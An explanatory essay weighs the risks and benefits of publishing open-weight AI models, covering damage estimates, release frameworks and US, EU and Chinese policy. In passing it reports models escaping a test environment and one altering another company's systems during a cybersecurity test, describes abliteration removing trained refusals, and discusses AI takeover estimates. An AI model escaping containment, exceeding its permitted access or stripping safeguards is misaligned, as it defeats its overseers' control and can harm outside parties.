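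For open-weight models, the most important omission is the attacker's chance of getting unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has this access, since people could still jailbreak the leading closed models, but they note that a further factor could represent the chance of getting it. Open-weight models differ most from closed models with strong safeguards in this factor, so without it the calculation gives the same answer for both. The risk models also don't account for defenders who improve their security in response.

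The damage factor can matter as much as the probabilities. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and to plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum in the Forecasting Research Institute's first question, the same rise in probability would add only 850 expected deaths a year.

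### An estimate that varies a hundredfold

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a new open-weight model would add to the damage from attacks on small businesses. The numbers in this example are invented, but none of the ranges is unusually wide for this kind of work.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers who would use the model | 50 | 200 | 4 |
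| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 1 percentage point | 2 percentage points | 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $1 million | 5 |
| Added damage per year | $200,000 | $20 million | 100 |

With the low estimates, the release adds one successful attack a year, while with the high ones it adds 20, and each does five times as much damage. The estimated added damage per year therefore varies a hundredfold, even though no single factor varies more than fivefold.

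The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme if their errors are unrelated. Researchers can allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor many thousands of times and records the product each time. If every factor is equally likely to fall anywhere within its range on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results in this example lie between $0.6 million and $6 million. But errors are often related, because an expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will tend to give high numbers for every factor. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the factors in each draw from the same expert, which keeps more of the spread in the results.

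The table also assumes that none of these attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. If the share who couldn't is between 10% and 90%, the added damage could range from $20,000 to $18 million, a 900-fold difference. Researchers have hardly measured this share.

Such a wide range can still be enough for a decision. A developer that would withhold a model only if it added $1 billion in damage could publish this one, because even the highest estimate is far below that. If the limit were $1 million, the range would be too wide to decide. The developer would then learn more from measuring how many attackers already have a good alternative than from refining the other factors.

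## Benefits of release, and how developers and governments decide

A developer should publish a model's weights only if the marginal benefit is larger than the marginal risk. The marginal benefit is the good that happens with the release minus the good that would happen without it.

Risks and benefits need to be measured against the same baseline, but developers have a reason to use different ones. A company could argue that its model adds no risk because people can already download an equally capable one, then count everything people do with the model as a benefit. A model that adds nothing for attackers probably adds little for hospitals and universities either, unless it is cheaper, smaller or better at something harmless.

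### What people gain from the weights

Some safety research requires a model's weights. Through an API, researchers mostly see what the model writes. With the weights, they can also examine its internal calculations and retrain it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that researchers discovered this way that trained refusals are shallow. One team found that a single pattern in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses, and abliteration exploits this pattern. Much of this research can also use last year's models, so a new release mainly lets researchers check whether their results hold for stronger ones.

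Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in remains the best-documented example of how open weights benefit defenders. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that closed providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of its sensitive data left the company.

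Privacy matters to many other users. A clinic or bank can run a downloaded model without sending its records to anyone. Tse and colleagues add that people can use downloaded models in places with no reliable internet connection. They also expect open weights to help speakers of languages that large companies neglect.

Nobody has measured the economic benefit well. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of open-weight models and had to rely on related figures, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. This estimate is a loose guide to the value of open-weight models, which may need an expensive server to run, and it doesn't measure the benefit of any single release.

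Much of the saving may be possible without frontier weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Hugging Face, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many others also signed, recommends keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. The advice is sensible, but it implies that many of the benefits come from models whose release adds little risk. Defence is the clearest exception, because defenders may need a model about as good as the attacker's.

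Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. Three providers handle roughly 88% of American businesses' API use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the open-weight developer Reflection AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The shutdown would not have affected a company running a downloaded model.

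### When withholding the weights matters

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh these benefits against the risk of mass-casualty misuse. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to have similarly capable models soon. He concluded that releasing the weights of such models would probably cause many deaths but might still be worth it.

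Greenblatt roughly estimated that publishing models of this kind would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt put at about 30 million deaths. An added 0.1% chance a year of such a pandemic accounts for only 30,000 deaths, so the full estimate requires an increase of about 0.3 percentage points or some deadlier outbreaks. The estimate is relative to a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards, so it covers all such releases together, and the tenth would add far fewer deaths.

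Valued at $1 million to $10 million a life, those deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To offset that cost through ordinary benefits, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models closed. Greenblatt doubted that they would. If misuse were the only danger, developers should therefore withhold the weights.

But Greenblatt worries more about loss of control, in which AI systems far more capable than today's take over from humans. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights might lower this risk by helping outside safety researchers and by showing the public what AI can do. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that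 total by one part in 16,000.

The balance differs for misuse and takeover because they depend on different models. Misuse grows with the number of people who can run a capable model without safeguards, and publishing weights increases that number. A takeover would probably start with the most capable systems, whose weights a few companies keep private. Publishing a weaker model adds little to that danger and gives outsiders a model to study. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

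That evidence could change. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. If a downloaded model did break into other systems, nobody could switch off every copy of it.

The larger problem with Greenblatt's argument is that nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in takeover risk, or be sure of its direction. Greenblatt concedes that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably raise the risk. The conclusion also depends on the high starting estimate. To reach the same conclusion, someone who expected AI to kill 0.02% of humanity would have to believe that open releases cut the danger by a sixteenth, which is much less plausible.

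Greenblatt declined to campaign for such releases, which would impose "a large tax in blood", but thought that people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against them. Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they could do research on new biological weapons. The benefits of release would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, which would provide much of the research value without the deaths.

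### Who argues for openness, and who warns against it

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the July letter on X. The companies that signed it concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. But they argue that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, so it gains from open weights whether or not the argument is right.

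Clem Delangue's company, Hugging Face, also signed. Its experience gives some support to his view that open models help defenders, but hosting shared models is also its business.

In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues supported openness more cautiously. They valued it because it allows outside scrutiny, speeds up useful work and spreads control over AI, but they also asked whether developers could achieve each of these benefits in a less risky way, for example by giving researchers special access. The July letter doesn't apply this marginal test to benefits.

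Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic has ever wanted to ban open weights as a category. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop terrorists or criminals. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

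Amodei mainly disputes the assumption in the companies' letter that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even when everything goes well. The letter is mostly about cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes patch a flaw within days. Amodei could therefore be right about biology and the companies right about cybersecurity.

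They also disagree about when evidence is needed. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test models before publishing them.

Amodei has a commercial interest too. Testers have to assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so of two equally capable models, the closed one will pass more easily. That reflects a real difference in risk, but it would help Anthropic. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, but Uren cites an anonymous source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Axios described the source as close to the Trump administration.

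OpenAI's position is less clear. It has published open weights and signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned that models like GLM-5.3 would make cyberattacks worse. These positions are compatible, because a company can favour open weights in general and still fear a particular model. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects instead that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Even if Ball is right, people who fear a takeover might welcome the slowdown.

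Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that defenders can adapt as quickly as attackers. He is the only one of these critics whose organisation does not sell models.

### Rules for deciding on a release

The simplest rule is to publish a model if it adds no material risk beyond the open-weight models people already have. Thinking Machines Lab used this rule for Inkling, and OpenAI relied heavily on similar comparisons for gpt-oss. The rule suits a developer well behind the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, where there may be no comparable open-weight model.

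For those models, the company proposes to widen access in stages:

- Defenders use the model first, so that they can find and fix weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it. The winners of a US government contest in automated security, for example, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internals.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows what people try to misuse it for.
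- The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The last step in a staged release isn't automatic, but Thinking Machines Lab hasn't yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it. Until it does, staged release sets the order in which people get a model but leaves open whether everyone eventually should. The company says it will publish evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions later.

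Tse and colleagues scale testing to how close a release comes to the best closed models, and they sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The capability thresholds are lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because open-weight models can lose their safeguards. The thresholds also depend on how well society can absorb the harm, so a model could move from red to yellow as defences improve.

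Under this framework, the amount of testing depends on what other developers have achieved, but a model that crosses a red line stays unpublished even if a rival's model crossed it first. The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" of the four factors behind a threshold but doesn't explain how to combine them, which leaves a developer under commercial pressure a lot of discretion.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that openness should depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Most models would stay open. Only credentialed researchers could download the weights of a riskier model with clear scientific value, much as they now apply for medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. They accept that some future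 models may be too dangerous for any level of openness.

Restricted downloads are the weakest part of that plan. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone put them online within about a week. The sandbox avoids this problem.

The rules give different answers in two common cases:

| Rule | Kind of test | A dangerous model no better than existing open ones | A dangerous model well ahead of open ones but behind the closed frontier |
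| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No material addition | Marginal | Publish | Withhold |
| Staged release | Depends on the evidence chosen for each stage | Could move through the stages quickly | Start with defenders |
| Scrutiny scaled to the closed frontier, with zones | Marginal testing, absolute red lines | Withhold if it crosses a red line | Withhold if it crosses a red line |
| Tiered release | Absolute | Restrict | Restrict |

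In the first case, the absolute rules may block a model's release even though attackers already have an equally capable one. Withholding the model prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of release, but it also stops a series of small increases from adding up. The second case resembles GLM-5.3, which was far ahead of earlier open-weight models at building exploits. A developer that looked only at the model's distance from the closed frontier could have missed that lead.

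### From monitoring to testing in the United States

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the US government's first serious review of open weights in 2024. It asked for comments in February and recommended in July that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights for the time being, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. NTIA assessed marginal risk by comparing open weights with closed models and existing technology.

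That advice was given when the market was different. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might leave open-weight models further behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months.

A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since controlling them would not have denied rivals anything. This put a marginal test into law, so each strong open-weight release would have loosened the controls on closed models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump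 administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed the same gap. The Commerce Department acted because of the models' hacking ability and had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The department could impose and then lift the controls only because Anthropic was still running the models.

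The administration also runs a voluntary safety review of new models. Little about it is public, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy thinks this is a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and the exclusion would exempt it from review. The exclusion can't be based on marginal risk, because nobody can know how much risk a model adds before testing it.

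California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers open-weight and closed models alike. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines by absolute thresholds for casualties and damage. But the law doesn't count information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so it contains a small marginal test with a pre-AI baseline.

### European rules

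The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues note that a company that changes a model enough can become legally responsible for the new version.

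A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its drafters recognised that developers can't monitor a model after publishing it, so the code encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, according to Özcan and colleagues. The test is mainly absolute, since a developer has to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable and can't justify them by pointing to a rival's equally risky model. It is unclear how Europe would enforce this against a Chinese company that posts its weights online.

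### China's interest in open weights, and its doubts

China's government has supported open weights largely because the country is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also lets ministries, banks and the armed forces run a model offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off.

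A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing open weights doesn't endanger China because few people have enough computing power to threaten the country with the largest models, and the one rival that does, the United States, already has better models. This marginal-risk argument works for states but less well for criminals, who can do damage with a single rented server.

Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers publish basic models after registering them, require a security assessment for frontier models, and keep most technology related to national security closed. Huang Li wants to bar publication of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read strictly, the condition about computer systems would cover every strong coding model.

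In July China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. On 16 October the government published draft export controls with 23 new entries on AI. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

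CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. That shift is uncertain. The ministry describes the revision as routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision also may not cover general-purpose models. It is more likely to cover a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find software flaws. Some exporters already have to register in advance, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared.

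If Beijing does restrict open-weight releases, countries that depend on Chinese models will be able to keep using the ones they already have, but will stop getting better ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

| Policy | Does it cover open weights? | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTIA's advice, 2024 | Yes | Marginal |
| US export rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | No | Marginal |
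| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | No | Absolute |
| US voluntary review | Apparently not | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Absolute, with an exception for public information |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Mainly absolute |
| China's draft export controls | Possibly | Absolute, by type of technology |

### If only one country holds back

A common objection to national limits is that another country will publish anyway. The strength of this objection depends on whether the limits apply to what people in the country use or to what its developers publish.

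MacCarthy argues that a US ban on using a dangerous open-weight model would make the model harder to get, because most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented American servers, and US law can reach both. The ban would push the model underground, as bans on guns and child abuse images do. MacCarthy is answering the objection that honest companies would obey the ban while attackers would download the model from somewhere else.

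Civitai's removal of models of real people probably hindered casual users more than determined ones, which supports part of this reply. A ban would also work better for the largest language models than for small ones that people can run at home, because the largest need servers that cloud companies can refuse to rent out.

Restricting publication prevents more harm when the country's developers are ahead, which American developers aren't. Attackers can already download stronger Chinese models, so American restrictions would deny them almost nothing at present. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that after the June order to Anthropic, the policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean towards Chinese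 models.

China's restraint would achieve more. By Raschka's figures for general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from about 1 September 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matches one from about 9 June. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and American ones kept pace with the closed frontier, attackers would wait roughly 12 weeks for an American release to match K3.1 Pro. That is a modest delay from one country acting alone, and it would help more against attacks that exploit software flaws than against biological threats.

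Hedlin would rather have the United States build safer open-weight models than leave their development to China. Safer models could help ordinary users, who might choose them if they were just as good, but would do little about attackers, who can keep using the least safe model available.

The claim that China will never hold back also looks weaker than it did. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. In July 2026 both governments were considering limits. American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, which they regard as theft of American technology, while the Chinese government was worried about what China's own models could do. Tech Policy Press also rejects the idea that Xi Jinping's speech that month put openness ahead of security.

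Amodei thinks that safety tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy would add an incentive by requiring a safety review before any model, open or closed, could be sold in the United States. Washington gives up that leverage before talks begin by exempting open-weight models from its own review. The incentive would be strongest for companies like Z.ai and Moonshot that want American customers, and weakest for a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home.
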